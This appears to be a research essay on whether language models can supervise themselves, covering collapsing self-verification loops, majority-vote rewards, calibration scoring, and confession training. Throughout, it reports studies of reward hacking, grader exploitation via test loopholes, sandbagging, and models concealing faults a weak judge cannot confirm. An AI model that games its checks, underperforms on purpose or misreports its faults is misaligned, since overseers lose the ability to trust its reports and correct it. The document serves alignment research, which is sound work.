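Cohere's researchers tested the closed loop on instruction following. A typical prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 had turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. Cohere's small model Command R7B wrote a response, judged it against each item, and received more reward the more items it judged satisfied. A rule-based program that played no part in the reward then measured the results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a computer can check.

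Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward rose. The researchers say this is consistent with what they call always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost every response.

They then added several safeguards. The model judged each item up to eight times instead of once, which made the reward less noisy. It also practised verification on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses when its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. Finally, a penalty discouraged "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed at least one item on the checklist. The combined objective was

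total objective = reward for responses + λ₁ × accuracy of practice verdicts − λ₂ × rate of "yes" on failed responses

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections. With labelled examples and three verdicts per item, accuracy reached 74.8%, and weakening an overly strong penalty raised it to 75.6%. Adding the model's recent responses brought it to 76.3%, and going from three verdicts to eight brought it to 77.0%.

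| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Own verdicts, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate verifier, GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Separate verifier, GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-based program | 500 | 88.9% |

The safeguarded loop ran for only 100 steps, so we can't tell from its 77.0% whether it would have declined or kept improving by step 400, when the unprotected loop had lost almost 19 points. The comparison with the separate verifier is also uneven because that verifier's result comes from step 200, but the extra 100 steps alone probably don't explain the seven-point gap.

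The safeguarded loop also had outside help from labelled verifier data, which the paper lists as a limitation, and from checklists from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. When a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier supplied the verdicts, replacing those checklists with ones written by the starting model cut accuracy from 82.4% to 75.1%.

### A frozen judge is a fixed target

The simplest way to remove the verdict term is to keep a copy of the model from before training and have it give the verdicts. Since v then doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, the generator can raise its reward only by changing its answers, but answers that are no better can also raise it.

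A verifier's false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers the generator currently writes. If a 20% rate comes from one kind of mistake that the verifier always accepts, that mistake gets a reward of 1, while a right answer gets 0.95 on average. Training then favours the mistake, and the false acceptance rate rises even though the verifier has not changed.

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure with a frozen judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the same model judged the solutions, and the researchers tried four prompts for it. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under every prompt. Under three of the prompts, the model being trained then learned to produce wrong solutions that the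 judge accepted, and its reward stopped matching its true success rate. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, training improved the model by about 20%, similar to training with an exact checking program.

So the loop can work, but Simonds and colleagues found the good prompt by revising it to reduce false acceptances, which they could count only because a program can check Countdown solutions. On a task without such a program, the three exploited runs would also have shown high rewards, and the researchers would have had no direct way to tell which run to keep.

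Their more encouraging evidence comes from calculus integration problems, which are easier to check than to solve. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B generated its own practice problems and solved them, while a frozen copy judged the solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, rose by 8% to 43%, slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has only 20 questions, so the lead over GPT-4o means little, but the model did improve. In a simpler integration task, the generator still improved even though the judge got roughly one case in ten wrong in each direction.

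Simonds and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge a different 7-billion-parameter model, which already scored 50% on the exam, above GPT-4o's own score. After training, the model scored 67%. GPT-4o was far less sensitive to the wording of its prompt than the small judge had been, and it resisted attempts to exploit it. The researchers suggest that judges may become more reliable as models improve, possibly faster than generators get better at fooling them. If so, the collapses seen in small models would stop being a problem as models improve.

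The argument deserves weight because a judge can apparently be useful without being the better solver. *Soft-SVeRL* also supports it, since both of its large separate verifiers produced big gains over 500 steps. But neither experiment had a strong model judge its own work. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o, a larger, frozen, outside model, to judge a 7-billion-parameter generator, and ended the runs early because of its cost. In self-supervision, whatever makes the judge harder to fool also makes the generator better at fooling it. The experiments don't show which ability grows faster.

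Freezing the judge can also limit how much the model improves. When Command R7B learned from a frozen copy of itself, it neither collapsed nor improved, apparently because the copy's verdicts contained too little information. In the integration experiment, the self-judged model improved and then levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the judge staying the same. They propose updating the judge along with the generator, which might let the model keep improving but would also bring back the drift that freezing prevents.

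### Agreement in place of a verdict

Shafayat and colleagues reward a model without having it write a verdict. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer serves as the reference answer. Each attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The method relies on the fact that a model's frequent answers are right more often than its rare ones.

The average reward for a question is then the share of attempts that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could exploit this reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. The loop therefore has the same weakness as a lenient verifier, in that the model can earn full marks without solving anything.

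At first, training by majority vote worked well. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems that weren't in those sets. With each set, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its starting accuracy. With two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

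On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the model's reward jumped, and it was now writing essentially random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. A similar collapse occurred on the MATH dataset when the researchers trained the model on the problems more than twice.

An overseer could spot a failure this crude without any labels, because the text turns to nonsense and the model suddenly moves far from its starting behaviour. Choosing the best moment to stop training before the failure is harder. Shafayat and colleagues recommend watching accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which still requires a few labels.

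### When votes track the truth

Later experiments help explain why the same reward succeeds in some settings and fails in others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Qwen and Meta Llama families on mathematics, science and graph problems. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains under majority voting, and they did so on mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer. Rewarding models for self-certainty, or confidence in their own text, led to collapse in every setting.

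Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what they call reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which a model's written steps support its final answer. When they rewarded the models for matching the true answers, the Llama models reached high scores on the training problems faster than the Qwen models but improved less on new ones. In mathematics, many of the Llama models' correct answers came with reasoning that did not justify them. The researchers interpret this as memorization.

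The researchers could fix the problem before reinforcement learning began. They trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model, though it had not helped the standard Llama model of the same size. Training on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not have this effect. The fix uses no labels during reinforcement learning, but it relies on them earlier, because the researchers kept only reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer.

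Majority voting works as a reward even though it reinforces the mistake on any question where the most common answer is wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this matters less than it seems, because training adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies them to one shared set of parameters. In the batches they measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions.

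The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the adjustments they cause point in the same direction. The adjustments from 100 mislabelled questions add up to 100 times the size of a single one if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated. The adjustments from correct labels partly share a direction, so in a large batch they can outweigh many unrelated errors.

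Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing how training on true answers and training on majority votes would adjust a model, given the same responses. They measured agreement between the two adjustments with a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. In the first batch for their main model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but training on the votes would still have made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

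They then corrupted the true labels, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share based on answer length. The length rule marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

| Share of labels flipped | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

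The noise correction causes the values slightly above 1. Training still moved toward the truth even when almost a third of the labels were wrong at random, but it moved away from the truth when the same number of errors followed a common rule.

This result is directly relevant to trained verifiers, although Wilson and colleagues did not test a model that reads and judges its own answers. A tendency to approve answers affects every question in the same way, so a larger batch would not average it out, and the same would hold for a tendency to favour confident or long answers. The false acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier is safe to use as a reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, the 20-billion-parameter verifier approved about 28% of the checklist items that responses had failed according to the rule-based program, yet training on its verdicts still raised accuracy by ten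 points. A verifier with fewer errors could do more harm if those errors had a common pattern.

The agreement between votes and true answers also has limits. Wilson and colleagues analysed their training runs only up to step 20, on one model, well before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse. Even by then, the two kinds of training had diverged. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when the model trained on votes and to 84.5% when it trained on true answers. The vote-based reward also increasingly overstated the model's accuracy during training on votes, with the gap growing from 9 to 15 percentage points. The gap stayed at 9 to 10 points during training on true answers.

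The more serious gap is that neither study covers questions the model got wrong on every attempt. The comparison of directions included only questions that the model got right at least once and wrong at least once, 164 of the 256 in the main model's first batch. Rahman and colleagues dropped problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts. When every attempt is wrong, rewards based on the true answer are the same for all attempts and so don't adjust the model, but a majority vote can still reward one of the mistakes. Self-supervision would have to work on problems beyond the model's reach, where errors may well have a common cause, such as a misconception that affects many questions.

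Many of the successes also come from Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues note that these models can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness. Improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that its votes contained useful information.

### Making collapse harder to reach

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, try to stabilize majority voting without answer labels. One version has the model answer a question and a rephrased copy of it. The most common answer to each becomes the label for the other, so the model has to agree with itself across two wordings. Another version takes the labels from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's past and present parameters:

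new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

With α between 0.99 and 0.9999, a sudden change in the model barely affects the labels at first. The method is a compromise between a frozen judge and one that changes with every step. A third version combines the teacher with rephrasing.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AIME is the hardest of the three tests.

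| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.8% | 72.4% | 3.8% |
| Majority vote | 91.7% | 78.6% | 11.3% |
| Rephrased questions | 88.0% | 78.4% | 11.9% |
| Slow teacher | 94.0% | 80.6% | 16.4% |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 92.3% | 81.6% | 17.7% |
| True answers | 87.2% | 86.6% | 24.6% |

Rephrasing alone prevented collapse on MATH but not on this dataset. Training with the slow teacher was stable on both. It also produced better results than training with a frozen teacher on all eight of the paper's benchmarks for this model, which fits the idea that a judge has to improve with its generator.

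The label-free methods matched or beat training with true answers on the easiest test but did much worse on the hardest. This is discouraging because the technique would mainly be used on hard problems, although all the problems tested have known answers and are far from the limits of what people can check.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead reward a model for consistency within a single solution. After each step, their method measures which candidate final answer the model rates most likely. A solution gets a higher reward if its own final answer becomes the most likely early and remains so, a pattern they found to be more common in correct solutions. The results were close to those of training on true answers, for example 51.2% against 51.8% on MATH-500 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But a model that settled on a wrong answer in its first step and kept it would also get a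 high reward, so the method adds a bonus for exploring less likely steps.

### Which remedies bring labels back

Each remedy either avoids outside labels or relies on them at some point, sometimes well before the loop begins.

| Remedy | What it does | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the verifier | Stops the verdicts from drifting but leaves a fixed target | None in training; the successful Countdown prompt depended on a checking program |
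| Update a teacher slowly | Delays the effect of any drift | None |
| Compare rephrased questions | Makes a consistent wrong answer harder to reach | None, but a separate model wrote the rephrasings |
| Penalize leniency and repeat verdicts | Reduces approval of failed responses | None in themselves; the tests also used labelled examples |
| Stop training early | Ends the run before collapse | A small set of known answers |
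| Teach sound reasoning first | Gives the votes a better starting point | Known answers, to select the reasoning |
| Give the verifier labelled practice | Ties the verdict to correctness | Labelled examples throughout training |
| Use a stronger, separate verifier | Removes the verdict from the model in training | None for new tasks, but the model no longer supervises itself |

The label-free remedies slow the loop but don't change what it rewards. A model that gives the same answer to every question still earns full marks when the questions are rephrased, and it also earns them with a slow teacher once the teacher has caught up. The stable runs suggest that such methods may work long enough to be useful, but the researchers used true answers to tell that those runs had stayed on course.

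Labelled practice is different because it penalizes the model for approving wrong answers. A developer could let a model judge answers that nobody can check while continuing to test its verdicts on problems that people can check. In the one direct test, on short runs of a small model, this kept the loop from collapsing and produced a gain of three points. For harder tasks, the method would work only if honesty on the labelled problems carried over to the unlabelled ones. A model that could tell the two apart might raise its reward by judging the labelled problems strictly and the unlabelled ones leniently.

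## Can a model be trained to report its own faults truthfully?

In the loops that collapsed, a favourable verdict raised the reward whether or not the answer was right. A developer can remove that incentive by rewarding the self-report separately, for its accuracy. A model that has made a mistake then gets more reward for admitting it than for denying it, as long as whatever supplies the reward can recognise the mistake.

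### Mistaken and misstated verdicts

Suppose a model accepts its own proof even though the fourth step has a gap. If the model had no information pointing to the gap, the verdict is a mistake, and the model needs to get better at checking. If it had such information and accepted the proof anyway, the verdict misstates what the model can tell. This need not be deliberate, since training may have taught the model to end most responses with "correct".

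An overseer who later learns that a model's verdict on its own work was wrong cannot tell from the verdict whether the model missed the fault or had detected it and misreported it. Rewarding accurate reports mainly addresses misreporting, since it gives the model a reason to use information it already has.

### A reward for the right probability

The two kinds of error separate neatly if the model reports a probability instead of accepting or rejecting. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, given everything the model can tell, and q the probability that the model reports. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts, penalises the report by the squared difference (q − a)². Since the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

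p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) measures the model's uncertainty and does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² measures misstatement and is zero only when q equals p. A model therefore does best by reporting the probability it actually has. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Many natural-looking rules are not proper. The table shows the average penalty for a model with a 70% chance of being right, under the Brier score and under the plain difference |q − a|.

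| Reported probability | Average squared penalty | Average plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a model is penalized by the plain difference between the score it gives its own work and the score the work receives, it does best by claiming certainty. DeepSeekMath-V2 scores its generator's self-analysis this way, so a generator that thinks its proof has a 70% chance of passing gets a higher expected reward by giving it full marks than by expressing doubt.

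The Brier score has a weakness of its own when the same model also writes the answers. A model can escape the penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a probability of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being right:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model reports q = p, the reward averages p², so a better answer always earns more. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an equivalent formula by supposing that each user wants an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold, then averaging the reward over all the thresholds.

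### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned about a question, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated a probability. A program compared the answer with a reference answer to determine the value of a. The researchers trained one version of the model on 20,000 factual questions that required combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems.

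The table shows calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Factual | Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
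| Mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Right answers and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The models became much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, and part of the improvement carried over to subjects outside their training. But an average error of 0.21 to 0.25 is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

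A model can be well calibrated without reporting everything it can tell about its answers. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured how often a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning no separation. On mathematics, the self-reporting model reached 0.67. A classifier built from the same base model, trained only to predict whether solutions were correct, reached 0.78. The self-reports probably left out information that the base model could have been trained to extract. When the self-reporting model was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, before reinforcement learning, it also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell.

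The weight on calibration also matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest report earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model would then earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model did roughly that. The table gives its accuracy on a similar set of factual questions with missing evidence.

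| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's accuracy by less than a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward did little harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost nothing on another. A badly weighted reward for honesty could therefore make a model give up on the hard questions where people most need its help, while its confidence reports looked excellent.

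### When the label comes from a judge

All these results assume that *a* records whether the answer is actually right. If a judge supplies *a*, then by the same mathematics the model maximises its reward by reporting the probability that the judge will accept the answer. The earlier verifier, for example, accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a model knows that its answer has a 5% chance of being right, it maximises its reward by reporting about 24%, the chance that this verifier will accept the answer. Tan and colleagues warn that noise in grading may carry over into a model's confidence in this way.

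A uniform distortion would be fairly harmless, because an overseer who knew the verifier's error rates could correct for it. The distortion is worse when the verifier reliably catches some flaws and reliably misses others. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a combined reward for a proof and its self-analysis, which can be calculated exactly for such a case. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the generator can recognise, and the format and meta-verification scores are both 1.

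| | Generator admits the flaw | Generator claims the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sees the flaw | 0.24 | 0 |
| Verifier misses the flaw | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The generator earns more reward on average by denying a flaw than by admitting it whenever the verifier is more likely to miss the flaw than to see it. The reward therefore trains the generator to predict the verifier's judgment on work the verifier cannot check.

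The honest report earns no reward even with meta-verification. A meta-verifier might well confirm that the flaw exists, but Shao and colleagues multiply its score by the agreement between the generator's self-score and the verifier's score. That agreement is zero when the generator gives 0 and the verifier gives 1, so the product is zero however accurate the analysis is. The generator also has no incentive to repair the flaw, because a repaired proof could earn no more than the 1.00 that the flawed one already gets.

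Lowering the proof's score whenever the meta-verifier confirms a fault the generator reported would give the developer better data, but it would also increase the penalty for honesty. The generator would receive a reward of 0.24 for reporting the fault and still receive 1.00 for not reporting it.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Its example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera, a person watching the footage still sees the diamond in place, but a model that predicts the footage may have represented both facts internally. The developers train a reporter, a component meant to answer questions using the model's internal information, on cases that people can label correctly.

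Two very different reporters would do well in that training. One translates the model's information into an answer, while the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and those cases are either absent from the training data or wrongly labelled. If the data includes a few wrongly labelled cases, the reporter that predicts human belief fits it better than the truthful one.

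### Models that learn both the truth and the judge

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, offer evidence that models learn to predict their graders in practice, which makes the problem more serious. They trained programming models with an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to measure whether the programs worked.

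In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters raised its pass rate on the flawed tests to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. Throughout training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what loophole might explain any difference. Other models rated the responses.

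The model first got better at judging correctness, around step 27 of training. It learned to predict the grader around step 47 and to reason about loopholes around step 103, but it began exploiting loopholes regularly only around step 164. When it reasoned about solutions that cheated, it defended them as correct 82% of the time at step 40 and 14% of the time at step 200. Over the same period, the rate at which it acknowledged the failure rose from 11% to 74%.

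The result is partly encouraging because the model became more willing to say that such programs were wrong as its own programs became worse, so bad behaviour had not destroyed its ability to report accurately. But no reward depended on what the model said in these interviews. If a report had counted as accurate whenever it matched the grader's decision, the model could have given a false one that passed, because it recognised the failure and could predict that the grader would miss it.

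Correct rewards didn't remove this ability. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, the share of cheating solutions fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the model's answers about loopholes hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and regular cheating returned in 22 steps. A developer who trains a model with reliable labels and later moves to a weaker judge could see the same reversal, although the evidence so far comes from programming tasks with planted loopholes.

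### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a design that tries to reward honesty even when the judge is imperfect. After answering, the model receives another message prompting it to write a report. The model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

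A separate reward model scores this confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it. This removes the conflict created by a combined reward, where admitting a fault can lower the answer's score.

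The judge sets the confession reward without a label showing whether the answer followed its instructions, which makes the experiment relevant to tasks that people cannot check.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on datasets unlike those in training. The tests were designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, invented facts and violations of instructions. On average across the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. That figure is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

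The most informative test used a deliberately weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write a text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge accepted more of these wrong answers as training went on, yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed in nearly every case where it had failed.

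### Why confessing might be the easiest strategy

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares probabilities of success to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess truthfully. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. Afterwards, the model has to confess or deny that it cheated. If a denial fools the judge half the time, an honest confession has the higher expected reward as long as the judge recognises it more than half the time. The chance of recognition should be much higher than 50%, because a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so.

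A confession is also easier to judge than the original answer, because the judge only has to confirm the fault that the model names, not search for any fault that might be there. Shao and colleagues relied on the same difference when they automated the labelling of proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for self-analysis does not fully use it, because the score the generator gives itself must match one that the verifier gave without seeing the generator's analysis. In OpenAI's design, the judge reads the evidence in the confession before scoring it.

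Confessions could therefore extend honest reporting to faults that a judge can't find alone but can confirm once someone points them out. That would be a substantial gain, because a reviewer who could never find a subtle error in a long program might still understand it when shown the line and an input that makes the program fail.

The argument weakens for faults that the judge cannot confirm even when they are explained. A judge that can't follow a proof may not follow an explanation of its flaw either, while a claim that the proof is complete still looks reasonable. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie, but a model can easily hide a fault that nobody suspects by leaving it off its list of faults.

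### Did training make the model more honest?

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since its reports in those cases were usually accurate already. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to name a requirement it had violated and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

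A more explicit confession is useful to an overseer, but not necessarily more honest. The trained model might be searching its answer more thoroughly, or the judge might favour longer lists of possible faults. To show that training makes a model more honest, an experiment would have to start with a model that gives false reports about something it demonstrably knows, then show that training on other subjects reduces those false reports. Tests that provoke bad behaviour may not provide such a starting point, because the model may not lie about that behaviour afterwards.

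OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This is encouraging because it suggests that the trained model rarely concealed its faults deliberately. But if concealment was already rare before training, the training had little dishonesty to remove, and the improvement must have come from something else. The weak-judge experiment would be more decisive with a comparison model that learned the same trick but received no confession reward.

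Results on one test became worse after training. The test measured sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, in this case because it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that most of the new failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below 50%. An overseer would learn from such a report that the answers were wrong, but not that the model could have given better ones.

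Even with separate rewards, the same parameters produce the answer and the confession, so habits that training reinforces in one may appear in the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't alter the model's ordinary answers, but the reporter still depends on the main model and could inherit its tendencies.

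Using the same model to answer and to confess may help because, as Barak and colleagues point out, the model has access to the internal processing behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about other models' answers. If models do not, this access may add little.

### False confessions and generic ones

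Rewarding a model for admitting faults could also lead it to admit faults it does not have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 models with implanted quirks and found that how often they confessed varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model without an implanted quirk also "confessed", giving a specific and alarming-sounding account, but the details largely followed from the question.

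When a task has a known answer, a researcher can discard a confession to an invented fault. On a task people cannot check, a judge would have to tell real faults from plausible invented ones, and if it rewarded the invented ones, the model would learn to produce more of them. DeepSeek added meta-verification to address the same problem in its verifier, but this works only if the meta-verifier can recognise an invented fault.

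*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) casts doubt on how well models can predict their own behaviour. The researchers gave models abstract descriptions of situations and asked how they would behave. The answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.16 when the question was about AI assistants in general, which suggests that the little the models could predict came mostly from common knowledge about AI systems.

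The comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* shows why a fluent self-report needs a control. A model can describe typical faults of AI systems without having looked for its own. But the paper does not test confession training, and predicting its own behaviour from a description is a different task for a model from examining an answer it has just written.

### From detectable faults to undetectable ones

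Training models to report faults that people can recognise would still be worthwhile if it produced a general habit of reporting, and there is some evidence that it can. According to *Split Personality Training*, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found that training models to report misbehaviour the researchers had requested carried over to misbehaviour they had not requested, though prompts designed to defeat the method could still reduce reporting.

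In each case the researchers could score the result only because they knew what the model was hiding. The hidden objective had not appeared in the training, but people could detect it. For tasks people cannot check, the model's honesty would have to carry over to faults that no judge could confirm.

Deliberate misreporting would make it much harder to establish that a model reports its faults truthfully. One model might report every fault it recognises, while another reports only the faults it expects a judge to confirm. Their reports would be the same on every case that the judge can evaluate correctly, so they would earn the same reward. Training on any number of these cases would not favour the first model.

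Barak and colleagues' best hope is that honesty is simpler than deceiving the judge, since a model that always reports what it recognises does not need to keep track of the judge. This is plausible for a model that has learned little about its judge. But Beigi and colleagues' results give reason for doubt, because their models learned to predict the grader as a by-product of ordinary training, well before they began to exploit it.

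An average error rate would also be less informative if a model misreported on purpose. A confused model misses faults that are hard to notice, and an overseer can estimate how often by testing it on similar tasks. A model that misreported on purpose could confess to thousands of small faults and hide the few that mattered to it, so an overseer could learn little about those few from a low false-negative rate. Asking for repeated confessions would not expose the omission, because the model would have the same reason to leave the fault out each time.

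OpenAI's word-counting experiment comes closest to the missing test, because a weak judge supplied the reward and a stronger evaluator determined what was true. But even the weak judge could recognise a wrong word count once the confession pointed it out. The next step would be to use faults that the weak judge cannot confirm from the evidence it has, but a stronger evaluator can. If confessions remained accurate, honest reporting would have extended to faults that the judge cannot reliably reward the model for admitting. If they became less accurate while the confession reward kept rising, the model would have learned to predict what its judge would reward.

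## Does skill at checking carry over to harder problems?

A model that honestly reports every fault it recognises is still a poor supervisor if it misses too many. Developers can train a model to recognise faults only on problems that have labels, so self-supervision depends on that skill carrying over to problems without them. The usual reason for optimism is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model might be able to judge answers to problems it can rarely solve.

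### Why checking can be easier than solving

Some answers are easy to test. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Similarly, a student can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, or check an integral by differentiating it. The check takes about the same effort however hard the answer was to find, so skill at checking should carry over almost automatically to harder problems of this kind.

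A checker can also reject a solution after finding a single mistake, without knowing the right answer, whereas a solver has to get every step right. Bad solutions often contain several mistakes, which gives the checker several chances to find one. If it notices each mistake 40% of the time, independently of the others, it will accept a proof with five mistakes only about 8% of the time.

### Where the advantage disappears

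Accepting an answer is harder than refuting one, because it means claiming that no flaw exists. For example, 8,053 is prime. Finding one factor would have refuted that claim, but confirming it directly means trying all 24 primes below 90.

A proof can also be flawed because it leaves something out, and a checker that looks only for errors in what is written will miss the omission. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 to a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The model split the problem into cases and overlooked one. Human experts noticed, but a 36-billion-parameter verifier from ByteDance accepted the step.

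Longer proofs are also harder to check. A verifier that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, with errors again independent, would reject about a third of flawless 20-step proofs. Making it more lenient would let it accept more of these proofs, but it would also miss more flaws.

Checking may also offer little advantage when the task is to recall a fact. A model that cannot recall the score of a basketball game cannot work it out by reasoning, and a wrong score contains no contradiction to find. Song and colleagues report that most of the models they tested gained nothing from checking their own work on information retrieval, or on reasoning tasks beyond the models' ability.

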